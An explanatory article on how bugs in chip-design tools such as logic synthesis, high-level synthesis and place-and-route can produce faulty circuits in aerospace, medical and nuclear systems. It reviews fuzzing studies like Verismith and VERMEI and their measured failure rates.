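# Bugs in hardware synthesis and chip-design tools as a safety risk in aerospace, medical and industrial systems

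## How does a chip design become hardware, and where can a tool introduce an error?

Engineers design and check computer chips with programs called electronic design automation (EDA) tools. An engineer describes in text what a circuit should do, and a chain of these tools turns the text into an arrangement of logic gates and wires. Aircraft displays, spacecraft, reactor protection systems and medical devices contain chips made this way. A bug in one of the tools can turn a correct description into a faulty circuit, or let a faulty circuit pass its checks. A safety function may then fail even though nobody on the project made a design mistake.

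In a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, *Tool Qualification Issues for Airborne Electronic Hardware Programmable Logic Devices*, Fischler, Edel and colleagues (2020) concluded that translating a design into gates by hand would introduce many more errors than the tools conceivably could. In practice, it matters where in the chain an error can enter and which later step would catch it.

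### From text to circuit

Take an over-temperature cut-off for a heater. On every tick of the chip's clock a sensor supplies a 10-bit reading, a number from 0 to 1023. If the reading exceeds 191, the circuit must cut the power and keep it off until an operator presses reset. Verilog is one of the two standard hardware description languages (HDLs), VHDL being the other, and in Verilog the core of the cut-off takes three lines:

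```
always @(posedge clk)
  if (reset) trip <= 1'b0;
  else if (reading > 8'd191) trip <= 1'b1;
```

The first line means "at each clock tick". The other two set a one-bit memory called *trip* to 0 on reset and to 1 when the reading is above the limit. The notation 8'd191 means the number 191 written with eight bits. Engineers call this register-transfer level (RTL) design because the text specifies what each register, or small memory, holds after every tick, without mentioning any gates.

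The engineer first simulates the RTL on an ordinary computer. A test bench, which is also written in HDL, supplies readings such as 190, 191 and 192, and the engineer compares the design's response with the expected one. This reveals mistakes such as writing "at least 191" instead of "more than 191". Designers told Fischler and colleagues that "there are always errors exposed the first time you do this simulation". But no gates exist yet, so the simulation models an idealised device.

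Logic synthesis then translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of basic elements and the connections between them. Suppose the target is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic engineers configure after manufacture. The programmable-logic handbook of NASA names flip-flops and lookup tables as an FPGA's most basic elements. A flip-flop holds one bit, and a lookup table stores an output for every combination of a few inputs. Now, a 10-bit number exceeds 191 exactly when at least one of its top two bits is 1 or the next two bits are both 1. With the bits numbered from 9 down to 0, the condition for a trip is

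r9 OR r8 OR (r7 AND r6).

The lowest six bits make no difference, so the tool can leave them unconnected, and the whole cut-off fits into one lookup table and one flip-flop.

Place and route gives each element of the netlist a position on the chip and connects the elements. The tool also reads a file of timing constraints, such as the required clock speed. According to Fischler and colleagues, the tool starts from a fairly arbitrary arrangement, works out the fastest clock it permits, and then makes a series of partly random changes that tend to raise the speed. Two runs on the same netlist can therefore give different layouts, unless the engineer fixes the seed of the random number generator. Cosgrove, Donaldson and Wickerson (2026), in *Finding and understanding bugs in FPGA place-and-route engines*, note that these tools often alter the circuit itself, for example by duplicating logic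 or merging lookup tables. The tools make these changes after most verification has ended, and their output is too large and too low-level for people to inspect effectively.

The end product for an FPGA is the bitstream, a file that engineers load into the chip to set its lookup tables and connections. They then test the configured chip, preferably on the circuit board where it will work. The NASA Office of Logic Design told reviewers of such chips that the HDL only describes the logic the designer wants, and that the actual design is the output of place and route. It said that simulating the HDL is not enough to prove that design correct.

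High-level synthesis (HLS) adds a translation step at the start of the chain. The engineer writes the cut-off as a C program with no clock, and the HLS tool works out the registers and clock ticks. Wickerson (2025), in *Testing and verifying the tools of hardware design*, draws the sequence as C program, Verilog RTL, netlist and chip. Herklotz, Du and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of High-Level Synthesis Tools*, describe HLS as increasingly important, even where safety depends on the result. Faults are harder to trace through the RTL, however, because the engineer did not write it and may have little experience of hardware.

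### FPGAs and ASICs

An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) goes through much the same steps, except that place and route produces a geometric layout that a factory uses to make the chip. Nobody can change the chip's logic after it is made. According to a 2016 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), ASICs tend to be cost-effective only in large numbers, and reactor protection systems and helmet displays do not sell in large numbers. That alone would explain much of the preference for FPGAs in safety-critical equipment.

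The nuclear industry has further reasons to use FPGAs. Many plant operators want to replace ageing analogue controls, and the IAEA found that engineers can verify an FPGA-based safety system more simply and cheaply than one built on a microprocessor. Makers that serve aerospace and military customers also tend to support their FPGAs for longer, and when a chip goes out of production, engineers can move its HDL to a successor. Burzynski (2022), in *Hardware Description Language (HDL) Programmed Device (HPD) Technology in Nuclear Power Plants*, adds that each function on an FPGA can have its own hardware, so the functions run side by side, respond quickly and need no operating system.

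The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had been more sceptical of the argument from simplicity. The foreword to its *Review Guidelines for Field-Programmable Gate Arrays in Nuclear Power Plant Safety Systems*, published in 2010, calls it a common misunderstanding that FPGAs are less complex than microprocessor systems and therefore inherently safer. It describes them as complex software designs that hardware engineers implement. The guidelines also state that even a relatively simple FPGA design mostly rules out complete testing. The cut-off shows why. It has 1,024 possible readings, two values of the reset signal and two of *trip*, so a test bench can run all 4,096 cases. Averaging the last eight readings to suppress noise would require 80 more bits of memory, with about 10²⁴ possible combinations. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take some 38 million years.

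Errors are easier to fix in FPGAs than in ASICs. On most FPGAs, the engineer can correct the source, generate a new bitstream and load it into equipment already in service. Burzynski describes the anti-fuse type as programmable only once, so correcting an error there means fitting a new stock chip. Either way, a safety-related project has to verify the corrected configuration all over again. An error in an ASIC is present in every copy the factory has made. Unless software elsewhere in the system can work around it, the manufacturer has to revise the layout, pay for another production run and replace the chips in the field.

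### Four kinds of tool failure

*Structural Mutation Based Differential Testing for FPGA Logic Synthesis Compilers* (2025) separates crash bugs from miscompilation bugs. A crash is the least dangerous kind of tool error because it is obvious. The tool stops without producing a netlist, and the project loses time.

In a mis-synthesis, the tool finishes normally but delivers a circuit that behaves differently from its source. For example, before a circuit can compare a 10-bit reading with an 8-bit limit, the synthesis tool must widen the limit to ten bits by putting two zeros in front, which gives 0010111111, or 191. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in FPGA Synthesis Tools* (Herklotz and Wickerson, 2020) documents an unusual expression in which Vivado, a design suite from the chip maker Xilinx, now part of AMD, widened the one-bit number 1 to 11, which is three, instead of 01. A similar error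 in the cut-off would turn the limit into 1110111111, which is 959. The heater would then stay on at every reading from 192 to 959, with no error message.

A single simulation of the netlist with a reading of 192 would expose this, but Herklotz and Wickerson note that engineers often skip simulation after synthesis on large designs, or leave it until late, for lack of time. Rob van Blommestein, writing in New Electronics' *Addressing safety critical FPGA designs*, also observed that simulation tests are not intended to verify the implementation tools. Van Blommestein was head of marketing at OneSpin, which sells a competing method, but the observation seems right. Engineers choose test readings to catch their own mistakes, and those readings may miss a tool's mistakes.

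A checker can also miss an error that the engineer or another tool introduced, even though it adds no fault to the circuit itself. Fischler and colleagues describe a program that applies the test bench to the finished chip but silently skips some of the tests. In the cut-off example, the skipped test might be the one at 192. Wickerson shows a subtler error, in which a checker reads the bits of the fractional number 1.5 by the wrong rule and converts it to the integer 48. When a checker declares two different circuits equivalent, specialists call the error an unsoundness bug. A team that drops other tests because of that result may be worse off than with no checker.

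The fourth kind is an interface that leads the engineer into a mistake even though every translation works as specified. Fischler and colleagues followed the development of an FPGA for a pilot's helmet-mounted display. The designers connected blocks of logic by drawing lines on a screen, and a line could end close to an input without connecting to it. The drawing still looked correct on inspection, but the tool treated the loose line as an extra output of the block, which was easy to overlook one level up in the diagram. If the line from the comparison to *trip* ended that way, the cut-off would never act.

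The next tool in that project reported many of the bad connections, but among more than 10,000 warnings, most of them about style or trivia. Clearing them all at up to two minutes each would have taken months. The team dealt with every error message, scanned the warnings for those that looked substantial, and left the rest. It is hard to call this plain carelessness when the tool mixed the useful warnings with so many trivial ones. Later simulation and testing caught the faults, so they did no lasting harm in that project.

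Of these failures, only a crash is certain to be noticed before the product is finished. A mis-synthesis or a false connection can reach the finished product if every later check misses it, which is more likely when a checker is unsound. Errors from place and route go through the fewest later checks.

### Why optimisation makes translation error-prone

Synthesis tools optimise a design because translating each line of RTL literally would produce circuits too slow, too large or too power-hungry for most uses. This optimisation makes the tools much harder to get right. Herklotz and Wickerson attribute the bugs to the complexity of the aggressive optimisations needed to meet power and timing targets. Burzynski writes that software compilers convert source code line by line, whereas synthesis converts and optimises the entire design at once and needs a designer to guide it. This comparison understates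 how heavily modern compilers optimise, but an FPGA tool must also fit the result into a fixed stock of elements and wires.

The four-bit formula for the cut-off is such an optimisation, and it is correct only if the reading cannot be negative. If the sensor reported temperatures below zero in the usual signed notation, a 1 in the top bit would mark a negative number, and the same formula would cut off the heater in a hard frost. The correct formula would then be (NOT r9) AND (r8 OR (r7 AND r6)). A synthesis tool contains many such rewriting rules, each with its own conditions, and applies them to one another's output. A programmer who overlooks one condition in one rule introduces a mis-synthesis bug that may have no effect until a design triggers it.

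Optimisation also makes the netlist harder to check, because its registers no longer match those in the RTL one-to-one. Equivalence checking addresses this with an automated proof that two descriptions of a circuit give the same outputs for all inputs. Engineers can apply it to the RTL and netlist of the cut-off without choosing any test readings.

Fuzzing tests the tool rather than any one product. A program generates large numbers of random but valid designs, feeds them to the tool, and looks for crashes and for outputs that behave differently from their source designs.

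### One tool, many products

Processors also go through logic synthesis before they are manufactured, so Herklotz and Wickerson can say that almost all digital computation relies on a synthesis tool. Designers have few tools to choose from. Fischler and colleagues counted three major FPGA makers, and the place-and-route tool generally comes from the maker of the chip. A bug in one release can therefore introduce errors into a heater control, an infusion pump and a flight display made by unrelated companies.

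Wide use also helps because many customers run into bugs and vendors correct them. Fischler and colleagues regard the major vendors' netlist synthesis tools as mature because these tools do not have to change with each new chip version. They have less trust in place-and-route tools, which do. However, companies rarely publish the faults they find in their own projects, so other customers may never learn of them.

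Shared tools are most troublesome where safety depends on redundancy. In triple modular redundancy (TMR), the output is decided by a majority vote among three copies of a circuit. If each copy fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least two fail is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. For *p* = 0.001, that is about 3 in a million, compared with 1,000 in a million for a single copy. As an illustration, if there were a 1 in 10,000 chance that all three copies contained the same tool-made error, that risk would be 100 in a million, over thirty times the risk from independent failures. Adding more identical copies would not reduce it.

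With the wrongly widened limit, all three cut-offs compare the reading with 959. At a reading of 300, all three vote to leave the heater on, so the voter detects no disagreement. In *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, Wyman and Johnson write that when hardware in reactor protection systems fails from a common cause, the failures are often spread out in time, which has helped existing systems to cope, but identical software in identical channels can fail everywhere at once. A mis-synthesised circuit behaves like the software, because the same input triggers the same error in every copy.

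The standard remedy is diversity, meaning that redundant channels use different designs. Kharchenko, Siora and Sklyar argue that it can substantially lower the probability of common-cause failure in nuclear control systems. How much it helps against tool bugs depends on what differs. Burzynski mentions loading the same HDL code onto different chips, and if the chips come from different makers, the place-and-route tools will usually differ too. But the same third-party synthesis tool may have produced both netlists, or the same checker may have approved them, and a bug in that tool or checker is then common to both channels.

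## How often does logic synthesis produce the wrong circuit?

Most evidence on mis-synthesis comes from fuzzing, which tests a tool on far more designs than any ordinary project would. The best-documented campaign is still the one Herklotz and Wickerson published in 2020. Their fuzzer, Verismith, ran for 18,000 CPU hours on five tools: Xilinx's Vivado and older XST, Intel's Quartus Prime and Quartus Prime Lite, and the open-source Yosys. The releases they tested are long out of date, so the figures describe the tools of the late 2010s. Later fuzzers have built on the method, but their papers give less detail on how often each tool failed.

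### How Verismith finds a wrong netlist

Verismith first generates a random design in Verilog. An invalid design would only test the tool's error messages, so Verismith builds the text line by line, tracks the signals, modules and parameters it has already defined, and uses only those in each new line. A configuration file sets how often each construct appears. For example, an operation on two signals appears more often than a plain number.

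The design must also be deterministic, meaning that its inputs fix the value of every output. Verilog leaves the result of some expressions undefined, such as dividing by zero or reading bit 12 of a ten-bit signal. A synthesis tool may then pick whichever result gives the smallest circuit, so a resulting difference between source and netlist would not be a bug. Verismith avoids such expressions or guards them with a check. For most of the campaign the researchers left out division, because circuits that divide wide numbers were too large to verify. Verismith also joins the internal signals of each module into one long output, so that an error inside the module shows up in that output.

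The synthesis tool then translates the design into a netlist. If it finishes without crashing, Verismith applies equivalence checking, which connects the source design and the netlist to the same inputs and uses a prover program to determine whether their outputs can ever differ at a clock tick. The prover may show that they cannot, return a counterexample that the simulator Icarus Verilog can replay, or run out of time. In one experiment, about 5% of the designs reached the 900-second limit, so it remained unknown whether their netlists matched the source.

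This check can miss bugs because Yosys prepares both descriptions for the prover. If Yosys misreads a piece of Verilog in the same way during synthesis and during the check, the two errors cancel out and the check misses the bug. Comparing the netlist from Yosys with one from another tool avoids this problem.

Verismith shrinks failing designs because one of several hundred lines is of little use to a tool's developers. It deletes half of the modules and runs synthesis and the check again. If the failure persists, it continues with the smaller design. Otherwise, it tries deleting the other half. It then repeats the process with the items in each module, the statements in each block and the parts of each expression. On 30 designs that Yosys got wrong or crashed on, this took 119 seconds on average, against 2,640 for C-Reduce, a program that shrinks C code. Verismith cut the median mis-synthesis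 case to 11 lines. C-Reduce lost the original bug in six of the 30 designs because it deleted so much that only undefined behaviour remained.

### What Verismith found

The table covers designs for which the tool finished normally but produced a netlist that was not equivalent to the source. The last column gives the number of different minimal examples that remained after reducing the failing designs.

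| Tool | Designs tested | Wrong netlists | Share | Distinct examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yosys 0.8 | 26,400 | 7,164 | 27.1% | at least 1 |
| Yosys, development version | 51,000 | 7,224 | 14.2% | at least 4 |
| Yosys 0.9 | 26,400 | 611 | 2.31% | at least 1 |
| Vivado 2018.2 | 47,992 | 1,134 | 2.36% | at least 5 |
| XST 14.7 | 47,992 | 539 | 1.12% | at least 2 |
| Quartus Prime 19.2 | 80,300 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
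| Quartus Prime Lite 19.1 | 43 | 17 | 39.5% | 1 |
| Quartus Prime Lite 19.1, without `$signed` | 137 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Vivado also crashed on 566 designs, or 1.18%. Herklotz and Wickerson filed eleven bug reports based on all these failures. Seven were for mis-synthesis (four in Yosys, three in Vivado), three were for crashes, and one was for a bug in Icarus Verilog itself. The developers confirmed all eleven. The Yosys developers fixed most of their bugs within a day, while Xilinx promised fixes in future releases. The XST failures went unreported because Xilinx no longer maintained it.

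The two Quartus editions gave very different results. All 17 failures in the Lite edition were traced to a single Verilog function, `$signed`, which tells the tool to treat a number as one that can be positive or negative and to widen it accordingly. The failures stopped when the researchers left that function out of the generated code. The sample was small, partly because Lite would write out a netlist only after fitting the design onto a real FPGA with a limited number of pins. Combining all the output bits into a single bit saved pins but made equivalence checking far slower. It can also hide errors, because two wrong bits cancel each other.

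### Two bugs worked by hand

The first bug is the one in which Vivado widened a one-bit 1 to 11. It needs a single line of Verilog, where *w1* is a two-bit input and *r1* a one-bit register that starts at 0:

```
if (-1'b1 == w1) r1 <= 1'b1;
```

The two sides of the comparison have different widths, so Verilog first widens the constant to two bits. Because the constant is unsigned, it becomes 01. Verilog then applies the minus sign. Two-bit numbers wrap around at 4, so minus 1 is 4 − 1 = 3, or 11 in binary. The register should therefore switch on when *w1* is 11.

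Vivado filled the extra position with a 1 instead of a 0, which made the constant 11, or 3. In two-bit arithmetic, −3 is 4 − 3 = 1, or 01. As a result, *r1* switches on when the input is 01 instead of 11. The circuit is correct for 00 and 10. Nothing in the design clears *r1*, so a single 01 input leaves the wrong value in the register permanently.

Yosys made the second error in a line that shifts the number 1 to the right by *w* times 6 places, where *w* is a three-bit input:

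```
assign y = 1'b1 >> (w * 3'b110);
```

Both factors have three bits, so Verilog keeps only the lowest three bits of the product. For *w* = 4, the full product is 24, or 011000 in binary. The lowest three bits are 000, so the shift is by zero places and *y* should be 1.

Yosys contains an optimisation that looks for a shift by a product with one constant factor and replaces it with a cheaper circuit. The programmer had forgotten to cut the product down to three bits. Yosys therefore shifted by 24 places, which pushed the 1 out of the register and left *y* at 0. The full list of inputs shows how easily this could go unnoticed:

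| *w* | 6 × *w* | Lowest three bits | Correct *y* | *y* from Yosys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 24 | 0 | 1 | **0** |
| 5 | 30 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 36 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 42 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The netlist gives the right answer for seven of the eight inputs, so an engineer who simulated it with a few values could easily miss the error.

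Both bugs involve the width of a number, and the `$signed` failures involve its sign. VlogHammer, a simpler fuzzer that preceded Verismith, also found errors in sign extension and bit width in Yosys, according to the Yosys manual. Herklotz and Wickerson credit it with around 75 bugs. YosysHQ, which maintains VlogHammer, lists open bugs in Quartus 17.0 that involve `$signed`, the sign of a shift operand and bit extension. Verilog's rules on widths and signs are intricate, and each tool has to implement them in many places. Engineers can probably avoid many of these bugs by stating every width and sign explicitly.

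### Fuzzers since 2024

Xu, Guo and colleagues argued in *A Novel HDL Code Generator for Effectively Testing FPGA Logic Synthesis Compilers* (2024) that Verismith's designs were too simple and too alike. Their fuzzer LegoHDL, which later papers also call EvoHDL, assembles random block diagrams in the engineering program Simulink. A commercial converter, HDL Coder, turns the diagrams into Verilog, SystemVerilog or VHDL. LegoHDL then runs the same code through several tools and compares the simulated outputs or, for Yosys, tries to prove equivalence.

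In three months it found 20 defects in recent but unnumbered releases of Vivado, Quartus, Yosys and Icarus Verilog, and developers confirmed 16. Fifteen of the 20 are crashes, which are no danger to a finished product. The other five are cases of wrong output, of which developers had confirmed only two. One of those was in Icarus Verilog, which is a simulator. That leaves one confirmed mis-synthesis, in Quartus, where the output of an adder became undefined during a reset.

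The best evidence on more recent synthesis tools is in Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs*. Their fuzzer, VERMEI, starts from a random design that the tools translate correctly. It simulates the design to find parts that stay inactive, then deletes some of them or inserts new ones, using patterns learned from more than 24,000 existing Verilog designs. Under the same simulated inputs, the altered design should behave exactly like the original. If the netlists synthesised from the two designs produce different outputs, the tool has probably made an error while optimising.

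Between December 2023 and May 2024, Zhang and colleagues used VERMEI to test Yosys 0.39 and 0.40, Vivado 2023.2 and Quartus 23.1. They reported 15 problems: eleven wrong netlists, three crashes and one endless loop. Developers accepted nine as new bugs. Six of those were wrong netlists, four from Vivado and two from Yosys. One of the two Yosys entries is doubtful because its title is a request for an extra check in the tool and describes no wrong circuit. The four Vivado bugs are harder to dismiss, and include errors in selecting bits and in combining conditions with shifts, similar to those Verismith found in Vivado years earlier.

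Two other fuzzers build on LegoHDL's use of Simulink. SmootHDL, the fuzzer in *Structural Mutation Based Differential Testing for FPGA Logic Synthesis Compilers*, takes a diagram with a state machine and adds duplicate states that the circuit can never enter. It then selects the variants that differ most from the original. Twelve of its 16 reports are crashes. The other four are a memory leak, one report about Icarus Verilog, and two about Vivado, one of which the developers had confirmed. The paper introduces its main worked example as a miscompilation in Vivado, but the example ends in a crash.

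*Compiler Bugs Detection in Logic Synthesis Tools via Linear Upper Confidence Bound* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents Lin-Hunter, a bug-finding tool with four ways of rewriting a diagram without changing its function. A learning algorithm favours whichever of them has recently exposed the most new bugs. Developers confirmed all 18 bugs it found in late 2024. Seventeen are in Vivado and appear to be crashes, because their names refer to functions inside the program. The other is a mis-synthesis in Yosys that occurs only when a designer sign-extends a signal with no bits. Zeng and colleagues describe the correct result of that operation as undefined, so this bug is unlikely to harm a real product.

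| Fuzzer | Synthesis tools tested | Reports | Reports of wrong output | Newly confirmed mis-syntheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegoHDL | Vivado, Quartus, Yosys (no version numbers) | 20 | 5 | 1 (Quartus) |
| VERMEI | Yosys 0.39 and 0.40, Vivado 2023.2, Quartus 23.1 | 15 | 11 | 6 (4 Vivado, 2 Yosys) |
| SmootHDL | Vivado, Quartus, Yosys (no version numbers) | 16 | 4 | 1 (Vivado) |
| Lin-Hunter | Yosys 0.46, Vivado 2024.1, Quartus 24.1 | 18 | 1 | 1 (Yosys) |

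Zhang and colleagues also mention DeLoSo, a fuzzer by He Jiang that targets bugs in complex optimisations of the netlist.

A program can sort crash logs automatically, but someone has to examine each wrong netlist by hand, so these lists are not good evidence that tools crash much more often than they mis-synthesise. Lin-Hunter's learning algorithm also steers the search towards crashes, because it takes its rewards from crash logs. Verismith and VERMEI put more effort into comparing outputs, and both reported more mis-syntheses than crashes.

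The totals also can't be added together, because some of the entries may well be the same bugs. The lists for LegoHDL and SmootHDL both contain a "SystemVerilog reference error" in Icarus Verilog and a Vivado crash with the same description. Lin-Hunter's list has a Vivado error in the same internal function as one of LegoHDL's, and another that matches one of SmootHDL's. All three papers share an author, Zhihao Xu.

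### Bugs that come and go between releases

Herklotz and Wickerson ran 837 designs through four versions of Vivado to test whether the tool improved with each release. They excluded 134 designs that timed out, which left 703.

| Vivado version | Failing designs, out of 703 |
|---|---|
| 2016.1 | 22 |
| 2016.2 | 22 |
| 2017.4 | 28 |
| 2018.2 | 43 |

The number of failing designs nearly doubled in two years. The first two versions failed on the same designs. Version 2017.4 fixed some of those failures but introduced more than it fixed. Version 2018.2 failed on another 17 designs that all three earlier versions had translated correctly. Fifteen designs failed in every version, probably because nobody had reported the bug behind them. One bug can make many designs fail, so the 17 new failures might all have come from a single programming mistake. Still, a project that moved from 2016.2 to 2018.2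 to get rid of a known bug would have picked up at least one new one.

Yosys's failure rate, by contrast, fell from 27.1% of designs in version 0.8 to 2.31% in version 0.9. Much of the improvement did not come from Verismith, because the rate had already dropped to 14.2% in an intermediate development version, before the developers fixed any of the bugs Verismith found. The rest came after they received the bug reports, which suggests that fixing a few frequently triggered bugs can lower a failure rate quickly.

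Zhang and colleagues later compared older and newer releases of three synthesis tools, running each fuzzer for one week per release. On the older releases (Yosys 0.15, Vivado 2020.1 and Quartus 20.1), Verismith found four bugs in total, LegoHDL three and VERMEI five. On the newer ones (Yosys 0.40, Vivado 2023.2 and Quartus 23.1), they found zero, two and three. With so few bugs, a difference of one or two may be luck. In a longer run, Verismith found four bugs in the newer releases, all already known.

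The most informative of these tests was a week on Yosys 0.40, in which Verismith generated 100,764 designs and found no bugs. Yosys had once failed on more than a quarter of Verismith's designs. VERMEI found a new bug in the same version. Developers fix the bugs that a fuzzer reports, so later releases pass its tests more easily, even though bugs it cannot trigger remain. A clean result from a well-known fuzzer therefore becomes weaker evidence of correctness over time.

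In a safety-related project, the version of a synthesis tool matters as much as the choice of tool, because evidence about one release does not carry over to the next, even when the list of changes looks harmless. Users have had longer to find the bugs in an old release, but staying with it for that reason helps only if the team keeps track of what other users report.

### What a failure rate means

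Vivado's rate of 2.36% does not mean that one real product in 42 contains a mis-synthesised circuit. A random design fails when it happens to contain a pattern that triggers a bug, so the rate depends on how often the generator writes that pattern. Suppose a bug needs a pattern that occurs in one random expression out of 2,000. A design with *n* such expressions then fails with probability

1 − (1 − 1/2000)ⁿ.

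For 50 expressions this is 2.5%, and for 1,000 it is 39%, although the bug is the same in both cases.

The failure rates measured with Verismith varied with the test setup. Quartus Prime Lite's failure rate fell from 39.5% to zero when the researchers removed one function from the generator. Vivado 2018.2 failed on 6.1% of the designs in the comparison of four versions, but on only 2.4% in the main campaign, or 3.5% counting crashes. Herklotz and Wickerson also found that, for the same computing time, short designs exposed more mis-syntheses and long ones more crashes, and they recommended about 700 lines as a compromise.

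The error rate for ordinary designs is almost certainly much lower than the fuzzing figures. Engineers write different code from a random generator. They seldom negate a one-bit constant and compare the result with a signed input, and many companies have coding rules against mixing widths. An internal error in a real design may also have no effect on the outputs, whereas Verismith is designed to make such errors visible. Customers would also be unlikely to tolerate a tool that ruined one product in forty.

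The rate need not be lower for every design. Real products contain Verilog features that Verismith leaves out, such as functions and tasks, and are often far larger than 700 lines. A team that designs digital filters may use `$signed` in almost every file. With Quartus Prime Lite 19.1, that team would have been much more exposed than one whose circuits handle only positive numbers, so an average over all users would describe neither team well.

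The number of failures is also a poor measure of the number of bugs. The 7,164 failures in Yosys 0.8 might all have had one cause. Herklotz and Wickerson treated two failures as separate bugs if neither minimal example could be reduced to the other. Checking this often took manual work. The method can overcount, because one bug may have several minimal examples. For Yosys, anyone can read the correction and see how many bugs it removed. Xilinx did not disclose its corrections, so the number of bugs behind Vivado's 1,134 wrong netlists remains uncertain.

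Quartus Prime had no failures in 80,300 tests with Verismith. If a fraction *p* of all the designs that Verismith can generate made the tool fail, the chance of seeing no failure in that many independent tests would be (1 − *p*)⁸⁰³⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/80,300, or 1 in 27,000. So, with 95% confidence, fewer than 1 in 27,000 of Verismith's designs would make Quartus Prime fail.

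That good result applies only to the kind of design Verismith generates and to the settings of the test. The researchers had to turn off some of Quartus Prime's optimisations, including one that combines multiplication and addition, because these used special hardware on the chip that the checker could not analyse. The test therefore left out some of the riskier code. Later fuzzers did find errors in Quartus. Besides the confirmed case from LegoHDL, Zhang and colleagues reported an incorrect sign extension in Quartus 23.1, which turned out to be a known bug.

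Some of the bugs matter in real designs. In one, Vivado passed on both bits of a two-bit input when the design specified only the lowest. Selecting a single bit from a signal is common in hardware design, although this bug occurred only under a particular combination of conditions. A member of the Xilinx user forum wrote that it "looks to me to be a rather critical bug".

In *SynFuzz*, Saravanan, Patnala and colleagues (2025) took a more direct approach. They left existing designs unchanged, including open-source processors and encryption circuits, and varied their inputs. They turned the designs into netlists with Yosys and two commercial tools, Synopsys Design Compiler and Cadence Genus, and simulated each source design alongside its netlist. They found seven differences between source and netlist, in three processors and one encryption circuit.

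Probably not all seven are tool errors. In the encryption circuit, two parts of the design drive the same register, which is a fault in the source code that simulation and synthesis can legitimately treat differently. Saravanan and colleagues sent their reports to the maintainers of the designs, so no tool vendor has confirmed a bug. The result still shows that a netlist can differ from its source in working processor designs, so comparing the two is worthwhile whether the fault is in the tool or the design.

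The same researchers took ten known bugs from the public Yosys bug tracker and ran the code through all three tools. Yosys produced wrong netlists, while Design Compiler and Genus translated every case correctly. The test favored the commercial tools because the researchers had picked cases on which Yosys failed. A fair comparison would also need designs on which Design Compiler or Genus had failed.

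## Do high-level synthesis and place-and-route tools make similar errors?

High-level synthesis (HLS) runs before logic synthesis, and place and route runs after it. Fuzzers have made both kinds of tool produce wrong circuits, usually through combinations of features that few engineers would write. The errors differ mainly in how easily engineers can catch them. They can still simulate the RTL from an HLS tool and apply every later check to it, whereas few checks remain after place and route.

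### Random C programs

An HLS tool has to fill in many details that a C program leaves open. Suppose the heater cut-off averages its last eight readings. In C, a loop adds up the eight numbers. The tool can build one adder and reuse it over several clock ticks, or build seven and get the sum in one tick. Engineers guide these choices with pragmas, instructions such as "unroll this loop" or "split this array". These pragmas should change the circuit's speed and size but not its output values.

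The best-documented test of HLS tools is the 2021 study by Herklotz and colleagues. Other researchers had earlier tested a compiler from the chip maker Altera, but only superficially, because so many of the test programs crashed it. Herklotz and colleagues used Csmith, a generator of random C programs that had already helped expose more than 300 bugs in ordinary C compilers. They left out pointers and other features that HLS tools do not support, and added pragmas at random. They also made "if" statements more frequent and loops rarer, since loops lengthen the simulation without making the circuit much more complex.

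Each program takes no input and ends by combining the values of all its variables into one number. Herklotz and colleagues compiled the program with GCC, ran it on an ordinary computer, and compared the number with the one from a simulation of the RTL. HLS tools contain their own C compilers, but the researchers chose GCC so that they would rely less on the tools under test.

Comparing only one result per program is a weaker check than the equivalence proofs in the Verismith campaign. Some errors can also cancel out, as in the Quartus Prime Lite tests, because the researchers combined the variables with a simple exclusive-or instead of Csmith's own formula, which made the simulations far too slow.

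| HLS tool | Failing programs, out of 6,700 | Share | Bugs isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bambu 0.9.7 | 918 | 13.7% | 2 wrong circuits |
| LegUp 4.0 | 167 | 2.5% | 1 wrong circuit, 2 crashes |
| Vivado HLS 2019.1 | 83 | 1.2% | 2 wrong circuits |
| Intel HLS Compiler 18.1 | 26 | 0.4% | 1 wrong circuit |

In total, 1,191 programs made at least one tool fail. There were at least eight bugs, but the researchers did not have time to reduce every failing program to a small example, so there may be more. Developers had confirmed or fixed six of the eight bugs by the time of publication.

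Bambu's high failure rate came mostly from very few bugs. Its developers fixed the two reported ones during the campaign, and the corrected version failed on only 17 programs. Intel's low rate may be misleading because its compiler was so slow that 540 programs reached a time limit, and the researchers did not count these as failures.

The four failure counts add up to only slightly more than 1,191, the number of programs that made at least one tool fail, so very few programs made two tools fail. A team that depends on an HLS result therefore has reason to translate the same program with a second tool and compare the two circuits. The argument is not conclusive, because pragmas differ between tools and the researchers could not give all four exactly the same input.

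### A shift that loses one bit

One of the Vivado HLS bugs appears in an eight-line program that the researchers reduced from about 113 lines. A variable *x* starts at 294,967,295, and a loop shifts it right by one bit, twice. Each shift halves the number and drops any remainder, so the result should be 73,741,823. The circuit from Vivado HLS lost a single bit, worth 67,108,864, and returned 6,632,959.

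The program reads the size of each shift from an array of six 1s, although the loop uses only the first two. The error disappears if the array is shorter, if *x* starts at a simpler number, or if the two shifts are written one after the other instead of in a loop. Xilinx confirmed the bug, which was present in three successive releases.

One of Bambu's bugs was just as hard to predict. A program that should have returned 256 returned 0, but only if it also increased an unrelated variable. A reviewer could read such a program many times without suspecting a problem, but simulating the RTL with the same values would expose the error at once.

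As with Vivado's logic synthesis, newer releases of Vivado HLS were not always better. Herklotz and colleagues tested three versions on 3,645 programs. Version 2018.3 failed on 62, version 2019.1 on 36 and version 2019.2 on 41. Some programs failed in 2018.3, passed in 2019.1 and failed again in 2019.2.

### Bugs that depend on pragmas

One of the LegUp crashes occurred only when a pragma told the tool not to merge a function into the code that called it. To find such bugs, a tester has to vary the pragmas as well as the program. Herklotz and colleagues used eleven kinds of pragma. Even if each could only be on or off for the whole program, one program would have 2,048 variants. The researchers allowed up to two hours to translate and simulate each test, so random choice covers very few of these variants.

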